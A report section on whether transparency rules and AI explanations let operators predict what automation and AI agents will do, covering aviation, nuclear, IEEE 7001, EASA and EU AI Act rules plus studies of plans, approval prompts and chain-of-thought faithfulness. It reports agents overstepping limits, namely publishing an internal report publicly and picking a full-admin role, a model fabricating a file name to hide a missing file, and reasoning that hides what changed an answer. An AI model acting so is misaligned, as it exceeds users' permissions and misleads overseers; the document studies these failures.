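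A companion document, NUREG-0711, addresses this problem by calling for trials in which operating crews run a simulated plant with the finished interface. Evaluators measure the plant's performance and the crews' performance, workload and situation awareness. Such a trial could test whether operators can predict what the automation will do, but evaluators could limit their questions to the plant.

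Skraaning and colleagues similarly conclude from the 737 MAX that designers should use realistic tests with people to validate any decision to show or hide automation. They also warn nuclear regulators that hidden automation may appeal to designers who care more about what a system does than about whether operators understand it.

### IEEE 7001: asking a robot why

In 2021 IEEE published IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes it as a tool for designers and operators to assess and improve their systems. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The American National Standards Institute's store lists IEEE (2021) as active, with no amendments.

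Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the thinking behind the draft. They wanted to make transparency something an assessor could test, so the standard defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For the users of a robot, the draft had these levels:

- Level 1 is a manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances.
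- Level 2 is an interactive version of the manual, such as a simulation.
- Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?"
- Level 4 is a function that answers "what would you do if … ?"

The draft did not define level 5. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarizes level 5 in the published standard as a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation.

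At level 3, a user can find out afterwards why the robot acted as it did. Level 4 comes closest to helping the user anticipate what it will do. Winfield and colleagues imagine a user asking a care robot what it would do if they fell down or forgot to take some medicine, and expect the answers to help the user build a mental model of the robot. However, none of the first four levels requires the robot to announce its next action, so it could meet them all and still turn left without warning. The manual could explain how the robot carries out its actions, but no level specifically covers this.

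An assessor only has to determine whether a feature is "demonstrably present". A system meets the minimum for compliance if it reaches level 1 for a single group, but Winfield and colleagues say that anyone who reports compliance should give the level for each group. They expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels, and recommend assessing the ethical risks to decide how high.

In one worked example, a fictional company designs a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals and decides that users do not need levels 3 and 4. The decision is sensible because the robot has only a few behaviors and signals them with lights and sounds, but it shows a weakness of the scale. The lights may tell people more about what the robot is doing than a "why" function would, yet the standard credits them under transparency to the public, not on the user scale.

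Winikoff and colleagues criticize the standard for providing too little detail about explanations. Their scoresheet includes a question about whether explanations match the system's actual reasoning, because an invented explanation can be worse than none. An explanation produced from a log of the actual decision is likely to be reliable. If a separate model produces the explanation instead, they suggest changing the stated reason in a hypothetical scenario and checking whether the behavior changes. For example, if a robot's explanation for stopping is a pedestrian, it should keep going when the tester removes the pedestrian from the scenario.

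The IEEE standard's definition of transparency already requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behavior, but its user levels don't test for this. The scoresheet has a separate entry for whether the system can report what it will do, which the first four user levels lack. Like the user levels, though, it records which questions a system can answer without checking whether people who hear the answers can predict what the system will do.

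Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can make people overconfident in a system. An assessor who checks only whether the system has a "why" function would not detect this overconfidence.

### AI in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been preparing rules for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. Its 2024 concept paper gives guidance for systems that assist people or work with them as a team. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that build on this work.

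EASA uses "explainability" to mean giving people understandable information on how an AI application produces its results. In this report's terms, that mostly answers the "why" question. The concept paper separates explanations for developers and investigators from those for people who use the system in operation. For these users, the applicant has to work out which outputs need explaining, then provide explanations that are clear, sufficiently detailed and well timed. Users should also be able to ask for more.

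The concept paper is non-binding guidance. Under the proposed approach, a company seeking approval would show the agency how its design meets each objective. One objective is that users can judge from an explanation whether the system's decision is appropriate. This goes further than IEEE's check for a feature, because an explanation that nobody can use would fail. But an operator who can judge a decision the system has already presented may still be unable to predict the next one.

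EASA's work matters more because the EU's general AI law does not apply directly to aircraft. Under *Article 108*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission must take that law's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. A 2026 amendment extended this duty to more of the Commission's rule-making powers in aviation, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Aviation authorities keep their own procedures for approval and enforcement.

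### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two articles on what the people in charge of a high-risk system need to know. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, in some medical devices, and as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The articles bind the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The organization that uses the system is called the deployer.

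Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can do to explain its output. This information helps answer why a system acts as it does, but a provider could deliver most of it in a document long before any particular decision. The article does not require the system to announce its next action.

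Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system while it is in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must deliver the system so that these people are enabled, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to interpret its output, override it and stop it.

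An overseer can recognize unexpected performance only if they already have some idea of what the system should do. Article 14 therefore depends on overseers being able to anticipate the system's behavior, although it does not use the word "anticipate". Charles Billings made the same argument about pilots in 1991.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept the wording of both articles but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or electricity supply, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most systems in use by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must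 comply by August 2, 2030.

The amendment also allows the Commission to limit several requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, for certain products if other EU safety law protects people at least as well. Machinery is now in the same category as aircraft, so the two articles will not apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, which are due to apply by August 2028.

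For most systems that are high-risk because of their use, the provider checks its own compliance. For regulated products, the check is part of the existing approval procedure, which may involve an outside body. Providers who follow an official European standard can be presumed to comply. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard had appeared, on how providers manage quality.

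It is also unclear how to test compliance with Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle a requirement for effective human oversight. An inspector can check that a stop button works without involving an overseer, but has to test the overseer to find out whether they would know when to press it.

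Article 4 of the AI Act might have filled this gap. It originally required organizations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but since the 2026 amendment it requires them only to support staff in learning about it. They do not have "to guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Article 26 still requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but it does not say how to measure either.

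### Does any rule test prediction?

None of these rules explicitly requires a test of whether operators can predict what the automation will do. The table shows how close each one comes.

| Rule | Questions covered | Closest thing to a test of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Section 25.1302 | What and why; how, where the mode matters | Trials in which pilots use the equipment |
| NUREG-0700, with NUREG-0711 | What, how and why | Measures of situation awareness in simulator trials |
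| IEEE 7001-2021 | Why; what the system would do in a given case | None; the assessor checks that a function exists |
| EASA's AI proposals | Mainly why | Evidence that users can judge a decision from its explanation |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Some of why; capacities and limitations | None specified |

Regulators have practical reasons for checking information instead of prediction. Two assessors can usually agree on whether a display shows the mode, and the answer doesn't depend on who happens to take part in the trial. Proving that nearly all operators can predict a system also takes a lot of people. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that more than 95% of trained pilots can predict what an aircraft will do in one particular situation. If the true figure were only 95%, the chance that n randomly chosen pilots would all answer correctly would be

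0.95ⁿ

This falls below 5% when n reaches 59, so the manufacturer would need 59 pilots all answering correctly, or 93 if one answered wrongly. To show the same for 99% of pilots, it would need 299 all answering correctly.

However, a much smaller test is enough to reveal a serious problem. If a quarter of all pilots would predict wrongly, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. Sarter and Woods found serious gaps in what pilots knew about their automation with only 20 pilots. A rule could require manufacturers to pause a simulator at chosen moments, ask a few dozen operators what the automation will do next, and fix whatever many of them get wrong.

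The choice of moments would matter as much as the number of pilots. A manufacturer that took its questions from the crew manual would never have asked about MCAS, because the manual did not mention it. The manufacturer would have to base its questions on the design, including the functions it expects nobody to notice and what those functions do when a sensor fails.

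## Can AI agents say what they will do, how and why?

Neither pilot over Atlanta noticed the text window, but it correctly showed what the autopilot was doing, because the software took the abbreviation from the active mode. The NASA planner likewise displayed the weights it had used to rank the airports.

An AI agent answers its operator differently because it runs on a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text. The model writes statements about its own work the same way it writes an email. This helps users a lot, because they can ask any of the three questions in ordinary words about any part of the task. But a fluent, relevant answer can still be wrong, because nothing guarantees that it describes what drives the agent.

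Some answers are more dependable than others because of how the software uses them. If the software feeds a plan back to the model step by step, the plan shapes what the agent does next. If it shows the user a command and then runs that same command, the display is about as reliable as a mode indicator. An explanation the model writes afterwards has no such connection to the action, so answers about why the agent acted need the most checking.

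### Can users spot a bad plan?

Many agents can write a plan and wait for approval before they start. The plan covers both what the agent will do and how, since it lists the actions and the steps for carrying them out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans. In the study, 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model far weaker than today's, for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and booking flights. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as it came up, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

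Three of the six original plans were correct and three were flawed. Participants who could not change anything trusted 87% of the correct plans and 86% of the flawed ones. Their d′, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad, was about 0.06, where 0 means they cannot tell the difference. In every group, trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, the same score a person would get by trusting all six.

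This scoring is a little harsh. The plan for paying a credit card bill counted as flawed, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time when left alone, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency task is a clearer failure. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in one step, but the agent performs only one action per step, so it always left one out. The tutorial had explained this rule and the plan was on the screen, yet 80% to 89% of the participants who could not edit the plan trusted it. When participants could edit it, the result was correct only 10% to 13% of the time. By Degani and Heymann's standard, these users had what they needed to predict the failure, since they had the rule and could see the state it applied to, but few put the two together.

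Participants' edits also lowered the average quality of plans that were originally perfect, from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. For participants who left the execution to the agent, it completed the alarm task correctly 95% of the time with the original plan, but 75% of the time when they could edit the plan.

Even a correct plan could lead to a wrong result. The plan for a trip to Japan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. It got the trip right 6% of the time on its own and 23% when users checked each action. Across all the tasks, a third of the executions that started from a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result.

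Today's agents make far fewer such mistakes, so these failure rates are out of date. People are probably still as ready to trust a plausible plan as the participants were, and they may become more so as agents improve, since supervisors of reliable automation tend to notice less. He and colleagues also asked participants to rate how understandable and predictable the agent was. The average rating was 3.3 out of 5, and taking part in the planning or the execution made no significant difference. They did not test whether anyone could predict the agent's next action.

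### Approving one action at a time

An agent can also ask for permission before each action. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Each request accurately showed the user what the agent would do next, but a long task could involve dozens of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

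*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automatic check that uses a separate model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

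Anthropic published these numbers to justify making the automatic check the default, and the testers had little to lose in a test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. The testers also did worse in longer sessions, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue probably explains some of this decline, but testers who click through requests quickly also reach their fiftieth sooner, so they may make up more of the later results. Even so, an overall rejection rate of 13.6% is so low that asking people to approve every step looks like a poor safeguard.

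The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the automatic check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

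Users treat plans differently from single commands. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read them. The participants studied by He and colleagues trusted nearly everything, but they were working on tasks that somebody else had written, whereas developers know their own projects. A rejection doesn't always mean that a developer caught an error, since they may simply prefer another approach. To find out how many bad plans developers catch, researchers would have to plant errors in plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

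Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscriptions have used the automatic check by default, so users less often see what the agent will do before it acts. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can make no progress, the software goes back to asking the user.

Two actions that the check blocked inside Anthropic show what a user could miss by reading only a summary of the plan. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent selected a role with full administrative control. "Share the report" and "set up billing access" would have accurately described what the agent was going to do, but the danger was in the method, as it was at Bangalore. In the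 first case, the agent chose that method only after its original one had failed, so a plan approved at the start could not have included it.

### Progress reports that leave things out

Agents also report on their work as they go and when they finish. These reports matter for anticipation because the user decides what to do next based on what the agent has supposedly done.

A developer's instructions can make a model hide a problem. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model made up a file name instead of reporting that the file was missing. Its instructions told it to reply with "NO other text". When the researchers removed that rule, the model pointed out the missing file. A developer who asks an agent for short, tidy output should check that it can still report a problem.

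### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Faithfulness is the degree to which a system's stated reasons are the ones that produced its behavior. A reason can be true and sensible without being faithful. For example, a model might recommend a hotel because the user's message praised it, then explain that the hotel is close to the station. The hotel may well be close to the station, but the model would have recommended it even if it were not.

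Researchers usually cannot read the real reason directly from a language model, so they change the input and see what happens. Many of these tests use reasoning models, which write out a "chain of thought" before they give an answer. The standard test has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)."
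3. If the answer changes to B, check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

The score is the share of changed answers for which the reasoning mentions the hint. If a hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions it in 12 of those 30, the score is 40%. For the other 18, the reasoning omits the hint even though it changed the answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results as 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not a reliable sign of honesty.

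Young ran the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, including DeepSeek-R1 again. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six kinds of hint, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. The scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. Scores also varied with the kind of hint. When the hint appealed to the user's opinion, the models mentioned it in their reasoning 53.9% of the time.

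The scores also depend on the method used to decide whether the reasoning "mentions" a hint. Young found that three methods of classifying the same cases produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, though the gap between the best and worst models is much larger than 12.9 points.

Most users would see even less than these scores suggest, because the final answer usually doesn't mention the hint. In a keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as evidence that models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the final answer is a summary that leaves out most of the reasoning.

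A more basic flaw in counting mentions is that a model could get a perfect score by mentioning every hint. Karvonen and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to explain its behavior and tested it on moral questions in which the user had stated an opinion. Before training, the model almost never attributed its answer to the user's opinion. After training, it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer, but also in 82% of the cases where the opinion had only agreed with it. Readers could therefore learn little from the explanation about whether the opinion had mattered. A good test has to include cases where the hint made no difference.

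Hints are also artificial, and strong models follow them less often. Karvonen and colleagues use software that collects many responses from a model, picks out unexpected behavior that arose without planted hints, edits the prompt in different ways, and counts how often the behavior persists.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a short function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than its first input, then adds its second input. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which does not affect what the code does, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

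The names "max" and "min" had evidently caused the error. Gemma usually worked through the arithmetic correctly, then stated a range that contradicted it. A user who read the arithmetic would have expected the right answer and had no reason to suspect the names. Adding a code comment to explain what the two inputs really did barely helped. Gemma was still wrong 73% of the time.

### From explanations to predictions

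Faithfulness matters to operators mainly because it helps them predict what a system will do. Researchers can test this directly by showing someone a model's answer and explanation, changing the question, and asking them to predict the model's new answer. They call the changed question a counterfactual, and an explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how well it lets people make such predictions. Research on aircraft, drones and cars has mostly lacked this kind of test.

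Here is an invented example. An agent reviews expense claims, and its actual rule is to reject any claim over $100 that has no receipt. It rejects a hotel bill for $240 and explains, "There is no receipt." A manager then predicts its decisions on four new claims:

| New claim | Prediction without the explanation | Prediction with the explanation | Agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same hotel bill, with a receipt | Reject | Approve | Approve |
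| Dinner for $180, no receipt | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Flight for $300, no receipt | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Taxi for $15, no receipt | Reject | Reject | Approve |

Without the explanation, the manager knows only that the agent rejected one claim, so the manager expects it to reject the others and is right half the time. The explanation raises that to three out of four. It is faithful, because the missing receipt was a cause of the rejection, but it leaves out the $100 limit, so the manager is wrong about the taxi. The explanation "Claims over $100 need a receipt" would have led to four correct predictions.

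*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the comparison in symbols. In its notation, slightly simplified, x is the original question, y the model's answer, e its explanation, x′ the new question and P the person or program making the prediction:

first prediction = P(x, y, x′)

second prediction = P(x, y, e, x′)

Only e differs between the two, so any consistent improvement in the second prediction is due to the explanation.

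Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply this kind of test to explanations that language models write freely. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

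People correctly predicted the models' answers to yes/no questions like this about 80% of the time. The researchers counted only new questions to which the explanation implied an answer, so in about one case out of five the model contradicted what its explanation implied. They did not measure how well people predicted the answers without an explanation, so the 80% does not show how much the explanations helped.

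In the same study, people's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with how well it predicted the model's answers (about 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match). This result is more worrying for designers because companies often train models on human ratings of their responses. That training could make explanations more convincing without making them more useful for prediction.

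### Evidence that self-explanations help

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable results. The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. In most of the tasks, a model read a short profile and made a yes/no judgment, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit. The second profile in each pair differed from the first in at most two details. Five other language models predicted the model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of its first answer.

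Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

This gain has the same form as the skill score for pilots, but its baseline is the predictor's accuracy without help. In the expense example, the gain is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 50%. For the 18 models, it ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes.

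Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The average gain was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest for predicting diabetes, at 43%.

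Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. These substitutes were slightly less useful, and the gain for the GPT-5 models fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The researchers see the drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But a model with no access to the original one's reasoning still provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer, which helps as long as the model behaves sensibly.

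### Do they help people?

The predictors in that experiment were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people. In that study, 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted the model's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

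Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the evidence for this is thin. The improvement amounts to 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be

2 ± 1.96 × 2.6, or −3 to 7 percentage points

so the true effect could be zero. The rise in confidence is much larger. An operator who feels surer but predicts no better is likely to check the system less.

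The participants' comments help explain the mixed result. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, but struggled when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. Sometimes an explanation misled them. One had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean the model would judge police work dangerous.

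Language models in the same study gained much more from the explanations than people did. A weaker model gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Results from artificial predictors, including those of Mayne and colleagues, may therefore overstate how much explanations help a human operator.

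### When the behavior is surprising

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models' explanations of their own unexpected behavior help to predict it. They used behavior that their software had found, such as Gemma's mistake about the range. A predictor read the conversation and judged whether a particular edit, such as renaming the inputs, would change the behavior. The researchers had already run the edited prompt, so they knew the answer. They took explanations from two models and tried five predictors, from a small model to Claude Opus 4.8. The models' own explanations did not improve the predictions.

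The researchers then trained the two models on explanations that their software had confirmed by experiment. After this training, the models' explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, so they made the stronger predictors less accurate, though they helped the weaker ones.

These results are compatible with the positive ones. A patient's profile has only a few details, so an explanation can include the ones that mattered, while a long conversation contains many possible causes. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behavior because it was unexpected, so a sensible-sounding reason was less likely to be the right one. Their result is less encouraging for operators, who most need explanations when behavior is unexpected. However, the study's predictors were also language models, and nobody has shown that people would do equally badly.

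The researchers gave predictors three tools that translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into words or labeled features. None of them improved the predictions either. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely showed that one had caused the other.

Without training, models did badly when asked directly what they would do under other conditions. The IEEE standard's fourth level for users calls for a function that answers "what would you do if … ?" Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B one such question, whether its answer would change if a hint were removed. It answered yes almost every time, whether or not that was true, while a much larger model from the same family almost always answered no. Both models would have passed an assessment that checked only whether the function existed.

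Training on the results of real experiments made the models' answers much more accurate. On moral questions, the small model after training correctly answered yes in 82% of the cases where the hint mattered, and wrongly answered yes in only 9% of the others. Both models also improved on new kinds of conversation. But a different model trained on the same data predicted Qwen3-8B's behavior just as well, so the improvement probably came from learning how Qwen3-8B tends to behave rather than from a model's insight into its own workings. This conflicts with the small advantage for self-explanations that Mayne and colleagues found, though the two groups used different tasks.

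If an outside model can learn to predict an agent, operators can get answers to their "what if" questions without asking the agent. They can also test a change directly, by giving the agent the changed task in a copy of the project where it can do no harm. The investigations by Karvonen and colleagues each involved 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and cost one or two dollars. That is cheap for a task that an agent will repeat thousands of times, but such tests cover only the changes that somebody thinks to try.
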